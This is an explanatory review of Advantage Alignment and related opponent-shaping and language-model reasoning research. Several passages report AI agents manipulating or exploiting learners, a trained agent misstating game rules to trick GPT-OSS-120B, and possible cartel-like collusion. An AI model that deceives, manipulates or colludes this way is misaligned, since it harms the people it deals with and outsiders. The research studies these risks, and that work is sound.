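Actor-critic, V-MPO and OPRE are reinforcement-learning methods that come with Melting Pot as baselines, and the prosocial versions encourage cooperation. Advantage Alignment leads them by a large margin, but its score of 1.63 comes from the best of ten training runs. Reporting the best run follows the rules of the Melting Pot contest, though it is weak evidence of how a typical run performs. None of the other methods shapes its opponents, so the comparison can't show whether Advantage Alignment is better than LOQA at this scale.

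The agents' behaviour depended heavily on β. At 0.5, most runs produced greedy agents that ate apples as fast as they could. At 1, the agents guarded individual bushes, zapped any agent that approached and harvested with moderate restraint. At 2, most runs produced agents that moved between bushes and left some apples on each one. This last policy was the best for the group, but the exploiters took advantage of it and it did badly in the evaluation. The score of 1.63 came from the bush guards, whose behaviour is closer to defending private property than to tit-for-tat.

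In the derivation, β describes how strongly the opponent responds to incentives. In practice, it sets how much weight an agent gives to others' gains and losses, and the researchers had to tune it. They used 0.3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 0.25 in the Coin Game, 3 in the Negotiation Game and 1 in Commons Harvest. Some tuning is unavoidable because the alignment term multiplies two advantages. If every payoff is ten times larger, A₁ grows tenfold and the alignment term grows a hundredfold, unless the researchers rescale the advantages first. Advantage Alignment is therefore sensitive to the units of reward, as LOQA is, though in a different way.

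### Climate investment

In an ICLR 2026 paper without Aghajohari, Duque, Ciuca and others applied the method to climate investment. They used the simulation from *InvestESG* (Hou, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), in which companies decide how much to spend on reducing climate risk and investors decide which companies to fund. By default, it has five companies and three investors and runs for 100 years. Each company pays for its own mitigation, which lowers the risk of heat, heavy rain and drought for all of them.

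Duque, Ciuca and colleagues found that the original settings hardly created a social dilemma. Even investors who cared almost exclusively about companies' environmental record barely changed the outcome. The researchers proved that, in a simplified version, a dilemma exists only when mitigation is moderately effective. If it works too poorly, it isn't worth the cost even for the group, and if it works very well, companies pay for it out of self-interest. The team therefore made mitigation 70 times as effective as in the original, a value they chose by experiment.

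In this version, Advantage Alignment agents produced the highest total wealth without any reward for environmental performance, beating even the PPO agents that had such rewards. They also cut final climate risk to about the lowest level the simulation allows, spent less on mitigation than the PPO agents did and spread investment more evenly across companies. PPO with summed rewards stopped finding the best outcome when there were more than two companies and two investors. The researchers suspect that having more agents makes it too hard to tell whose actions produced the shared reward.

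The selfish PPO agents spent too much on mitigation, and at the wrong times, whereas a social dilemma should make selfish companies spend too little. Part of the gain from Advantage Alignment must therefore have come from better timing and coordination, and it is unclear how much came from overcoming free-riding. The link to real climate policy is also weak. Hou and colleagues had calibrated their simulation so that limiting warming to 1.5°C took $2.3 trillion of mitigation a year, but with mitigation 70 times as effective, it would take about $33 billion.

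### Cooperation or manipulation

The same mathematics can describe manipulation. The agent maximises only its own return, and A₂ appears in the formula because changing the opponent's rewards is a way to change its behaviour. Two agents that can both do this have reason to treat each other well, but an agent facing a weaker learner has less reason to. M-FOS, for example, extorted naive learners. On this view, an AI system that predicts how people respond to rewards could steer them for its own benefit, and might build trust to exploit it later.

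Experiments with other methods suggest that where an agent steers others depends on its goal. In 2020, Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan trained agents against neural networks that imitated how people learn, then used them to influence real people. In a game of trust, an agent that maximised its own earnings exploited its human partners, while one trained for fairness guided them towards equal earnings. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes a cooperative version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which the researchers changed the shaping agent's payoffs so that it earned the most from mutual cooperation.

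The derivation of Advantage Alignment supports part of this worry, because it covers influence through incentives and does not require the result to be fair. It does not cover deception. It assumes that the opponent acts on Q-values that correctly reflect the agent's policy, so the agent can't profit from a false reputation. The alignment term also discourages late betrayal, since a long run of good results makes the agent more inclined to help the opponent. Any incentive to betray comes from A₁, the term that ordinary selfish learners also have.

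The tests show only mild exploitation by Advantage Alignment agents. In the Negotiation Game, they earned 0.44 against Always Cooperate, which earned 0.39, whereas PPO earned 0.52 against it and Always Cooperate earned about 0.25. But these opponents had fixed policies, and the experiments did not test what an Advantage Alignment agent does to a weaker opponent that is still learning, which is the case that matters most for manipulation.

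## Language models: reasoning, credit assignment and cooperation (October 2024 to 2026)

Applying Advantage Alignment to language models requires good estimates of how much each move helped. Aghajohari had already worked on making such estimates in the first of two papers on training language models to reason.

### Credit for single steps

A language model working on a maths problem writes many steps and usually gets a reward only at the end, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps earned the reward. PPO trains a second network, the value network, to predict how likely an unfinished solution is to succeed. A step's advantage is how much that prediction changes when the step is added.

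In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) checked these predictions by having the model finish each partial solution 256 times and counting the successes. The value network often rated hopeless partial solutions as promising. For most of training, it did little better than chance at choosing the best of five possible next steps, although a standard measure of fit suggested it was well trained. Its errors grew towards the end of a solution. The researchers suspect it had memorised typical openings and could not accurately evaluate the more varied steps that follow.

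VinePPO drops the value network. It feeds each partial solution back to the model, samples nine new completions and uses the share that reach the correct answer as the value. If three of nine completions sampled from before a step are correct, and six of nine sampled from after it are, the step's advantage is +1/3. The model does not train on these completions.

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and on the harder competition problems of MATH. VinePPO had the highest test accuracy on both, whether the model had 1.1 billion or 7 billion parameters. The extra sampling made each training iteration up to five times slower for the small model and twice as slow for the large one. But VinePPO needed far fewer iterations, so it matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time with the small model and two thirds with the large one. Two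 model sizes are too few to show whether the saving keeps shrinking as models grow.

### Reasoning in chunks

Longer reasoning often raises accuracy, but a transformer compares each new token (a word or part of a word) with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of the reasoning quadruples this part of the computation. *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) limits how much text the model has in view. Its method, Delethink, stops the model after 8,000 tokens, clears the context and restarts it with the question and the last 4,000 tokens it wrote. The model then writes another 4,000 tokens, and the cycle repeats. Since the context never exceeds about 8,000 tokens plus the question, total computation grows only in proportion to the length of the reasoning. Training rewards only right answers, so the model has to learn to write down, before each restart, what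 it will need afterwards.

With five chunks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with Delethink could reason for 24,000 tokens. It did at least as well on competition maths as the same model trained with all 24,000 tokens in view. When the researchers let both models reason for longer than in training, the Delethink model kept improving up to 128,000 tokens, while the other levelled off.

Delethink saved little time at 24,000 tokens, where a training step took 215 seconds instead of 248.5. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that at an average length of 96,000 tokens, training would take 7 months on one H100 graphics processor instead of 27. They based both figures on the time for a single training step, and their own run with a 96,000-token limit lasted only 150 steps. They lacked the resources to train larger models, but tried Delethink on two of them without training. It worked nearly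 as well as ordinary reasoning on most tasks and worse on large crosswords, where the model has to remember many filled-in words.

Aghajohari co-authored *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025), which found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 became less accurate when it reasoned past a certain length and was more likely to give harmful information than its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3.

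### How ordinary training makes language models greedy

Aghajohari returned to cooperation in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, released in November 2025 with Dereck Piche and Mohammed Muqeeth as lead authors. Mila lists it as accepted by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in November 2026. The small networks in the earlier papers started from nothing, whereas language models have absorbed human norms and might cooperate without special training. The researchers tested this in three games, each with two players and ten rounds:

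- **Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma.** Mutual cooperation pays each player 3 points a round and mutual defection pays 1. The instructions call the actions A and B and leave out the game's name, because the models have probably read about it.
- **Split No-Comm.** The players divide hats, books and balls. An item is worth 1 or 10 to a player, and both players know all the values. They submit claims at the same time, and the proportional rule from the Negotiation Game turns these into shares.
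- **Trust-and-Split.** The players divide ten coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both claim coins at the same time. They see each other's hands and claims before the next round.

In Trust-and-Split, two players who always claim everything get five coins each, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other. If the player with the losing hand claims nothing, the other gets all ten coins, worth 100. Each player therefore averages 27.5 per round if both always claim everything, and 50 if they cooperate. But to cooperate, they must tell the truth about their hands and trust each other to claim nothing when holding the losing hand.

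Piche and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to train Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, each playing against itself. All the models became greedy in every game. In Trust-and-Split, they reported their hands honestly and then claimed all the coins.

It is less clear how cooperative the models were at the start. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they all began above the payoff for mutual defection, but players choosing at random would too, averaging 2.25. In the other two games, the Qwen models did better than greedy play for a while before they collapsed, whereas the Llama and Gemma models started low and went straight to greedy play. Newer models may start out less cooperative. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models consistently defect in single-round dilemmas, with or without reasoning.

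### Adapting Advantage Alignment

Piche and colleagues kept the Advantage Alignment formula and changed how they estimated the advantages. VinePPO had shown that value networks are unreliable, but sampling fresh completions from every point in a ten-round game would cost too much. The researchers instead played a group of K complete games with the same random seed, so that the same hands or item values came up in each. The advantage at round t of game k is then

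Aₖ(t) ≈ Gₖ(t) − (1/(K − 1)) Σₘ≠ₖ Gₘ(t)

Here G(t) is the agent's discounted return from round t onwards, and the sum runs over the other games in the group. This group-relative baseline removes the effect of a lucky or unlucky deal, but it is still a rough estimate because the games diverge after the first round. If the opponent is already retaliating in one game, even a sensible move there can appear to have a negative advantage.

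In half of the training games, the opponent was an older version of the agent. The researchers stored each version as a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the base model, so keeping many versions took little storage. They also had to tune β, the weight of the alignment term, and chose values from 0.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma to 2 in Trust-and-Split. When β was too large, agents could inflate the term by making their own advantages negative, since the product of two negative numbers is positive.

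They then removed one component at a time and ran each test three times. Without the alignment term, every agent became greedy, even with older opponents. Without the older opponents, agents became greedy in Split No-Comm but did as well as before in Trust-and-Split. Without the group-relative baseline, agents failed to learn in Trust-and-Split but did almost as well as before in Split No-Comm.

### Tests against greedy and learning opponents

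The main results come from eight runs per game with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents cooperated with each other. Against a defector, they lost only the first round. The table gives average payoffs per round in the other two games. Where there are two numbers, the first is the payoff of the agent named first.

| | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
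| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Unconditional cooperator and greedy | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and unconditional cooperator | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |

Full cooperation would yield 127.5 in Split No-Comm and 50 in Trust-and-Split. In both games, Advantage Alignment agents therefore got about three fifths of the possible gain over mutual greed, compared with a quarter for the small networks in the Negotiation Game. Two of the eight runs in each game ended in greed, so the other six got about four fifths of that gain on average. In the failed runs, the probabilities used for training drifted from those used to generate text, and the models often stopped following the required output format.

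An opponent earns less by playing greedily against these agents than by playing as they do (30.0 instead of 41.6 in Trust-and-Split). The agents exploit unconditional cooperators, but the cooperators still earn more than greedy players do against each other. Instructing an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other games.

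Piche and colleagues also trained new agents to maximize their own reward against a single opponent in Trust-and-Split, which is a harder test than play against fixed strategies. After about 50 training steps, a 7-billion-parameter agent began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model. In some rounds it misstated the rules, for example by writing that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this and let it take the coins. A single run against GPT-5 nano, another OpenAI model, had a similar result. Against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, new agents could not gain by exploitation and learned to cooperate.

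The comparison is uneven because GPT-OSS-120B had no training in the game and ran with low reasoning effort, while each Advantage Alignment agent had trained on the game for about 48 hours. Even so, this is the best evidence that the method produces agents that are hard to exploit. It is also relevant to the worry about manipulation, since the opponent was still learning and the agent's behaviour led it to cooperate. However, the agent was frozen, so it could not learn to exploit the opponent.

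So far, the method has worked only with Qwen 2.5 models. The researchers tried the same settings on Olmo 3, another 7-billion-parameter model, and all three runs broke down after about 400 steps.

### Shaping that exploits

A month earlier, Marta Emili Garcia Segura, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi had shown in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* that a language model can exploit another by shaping what it learns. Their method, ShapeLLM, adapts M-FOS. One agent, the shaper, plays five games of 20 rounds against a naive learner that updates after every game. The shaper's prompt includes a running count of past outcomes. The shaper updates only after all five games, so its reward depends on what the other agent learns.

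In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper earned 3.96 points per round and the learner 0.10, although the learner could have earned at least 1 by always defecting. In the Stag Hunt, where both players do best if they hunt together but either can play safe alone, the shaper raised both players' payoffs from 1.30 to 3.96. When the shaper's payoffs were changed to favour mutual cooperation, the learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma earned 2.86 instead of 0.10.

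These experiments used one small model whose only moves were single tokens, but they show that results depend heavily on the shaper's incentives. Piche and colleagues did not train any Advantage Alignment agents against naive learners, and exploitation might earn those agents more reward against naive learners than against copies of themselves.

### Toy games, better rules and collusion

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli doubts that testing current models on toy dilemmas reveals much about advanced agents. The games are simple, they appear in the models' training data, and small changes in wording can change the result. Models may also recognise that they are being tested, or cooperate only because they are bad at pursuing goals. She proposes measuring specific properties of agents instead, such as how easily others can exploit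 them.

Piche and colleagues avoid some of these problems. They disguised the Prisoner's Dilemma, invented a new game and trained their agents to pursue payoffs, so the cooperation is unlikely to come from weak goals. They also measured exploitability by training opponents against their agents. But they found that behaviour can depend on the format a model must use to state its action. They trained a separate agent for each game, so it is unknown whether an agent that learned to reciprocate over coins would do so in any other setting.

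In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde prefers changing the rules of interaction to changing the agents, because a platform's operator may have little control over the agents that use it. He reports results from CoopEval on a scale where 0 is universal defection and 1 is full cooperation. Six language models averaged 0.07 with no mechanism and 0.59 when the same players met repeatedly. They averaged 0.70 when they could delegate their moves to a mediator and 0.80 when they could agree on contracts with payments.

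On the same kind of scale, Advantage Alignment agents score about 0.6 with their own copies in the two splitting games. The games and models differ too much to rank the methods, but the contracts worked without any special training. Tewolde and colleagues also found that repetition produces sharply less cooperation when partners vary. This could be a serious problem for Advantage Alignment, whose agents kept the same partner for all ten rounds and learned to respond to that partner's past moves.

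Contracts need someone to enforce them, and mediators need everyone's trust. Without enforcement or that trust, agents have to protect themselves. Their owners have a selfish reason to use Advantage Alignment, because agents trained with it lose little to greedy opponents and earn much more with each other.

Cooperation between agents can also harm outsiders. Tewolde warns of collusion, as do Lewis Hammond and others in their 2025 report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. The Advantage Alignment formula contains only the players' own advantages, so harm to outsiders has no effect on training. Two sellers trained this way could learn to keep prices high and punish each other for undercutting, as cartels do. None of the games in Aghajohari's papers has a third party who loses when the players cooperate, so the experiments provide no evidence on this risk.

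### Other routes to reciprocity

The climate study by Duque and colleagues applied Advantage Alignment directly, but other work from 2026 explores alternatives to it. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got agents to cooperate in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with ordinary reinforcement learning. Each agent played half of its games against another learner and half against a randomly chosen fixed strategy. It did not know which it was facing, so it had to infer its opponent's strategy from the moves and adapt during the game.

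An agent that adapts like this can be extorted. When two such agents try to extort each other, each gives the other a reason to cooperate more. When the researchers revealed the opponent's identity or left out the random strategies, the agents learned to defect.

This may explain why older copies were not enough to prevent greed when Piche and colleagues removed the alignment term. Copies of an increasingly greedy agent are much alike, so the agent gains little from adapting to them. Weis and colleagues tested only small networks in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If their approach also works for language models in games like Trust-and-Split, the alignment term may be unnecessary there.

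Another obstacle is that Advantage Alignment needs the other agent's advantages during training, which competing companies are unlikely to share. Lee and colleagues trained a network to serve as the learning rule. Once trained, it updates an agent using only that agent's own experience and payoffs. It ranked first in their tournament of opponent-shaping methods across five small games. But when two copies of the rule played each other during its development, the researchers credited both with the average of their scores, so part of the cooperation comes from shared reward, as in Best Response Shaping.

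Reputation may be more useful in larger groups, where agents often meet partners they do not know. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), agents that learned from both gossip and their own experience did better in a ten-player donation game than opponent-shaping baselines, including LOLA. In CoopEval, language models without such training made poor use of reputation, scoring at most 0.32 with it.
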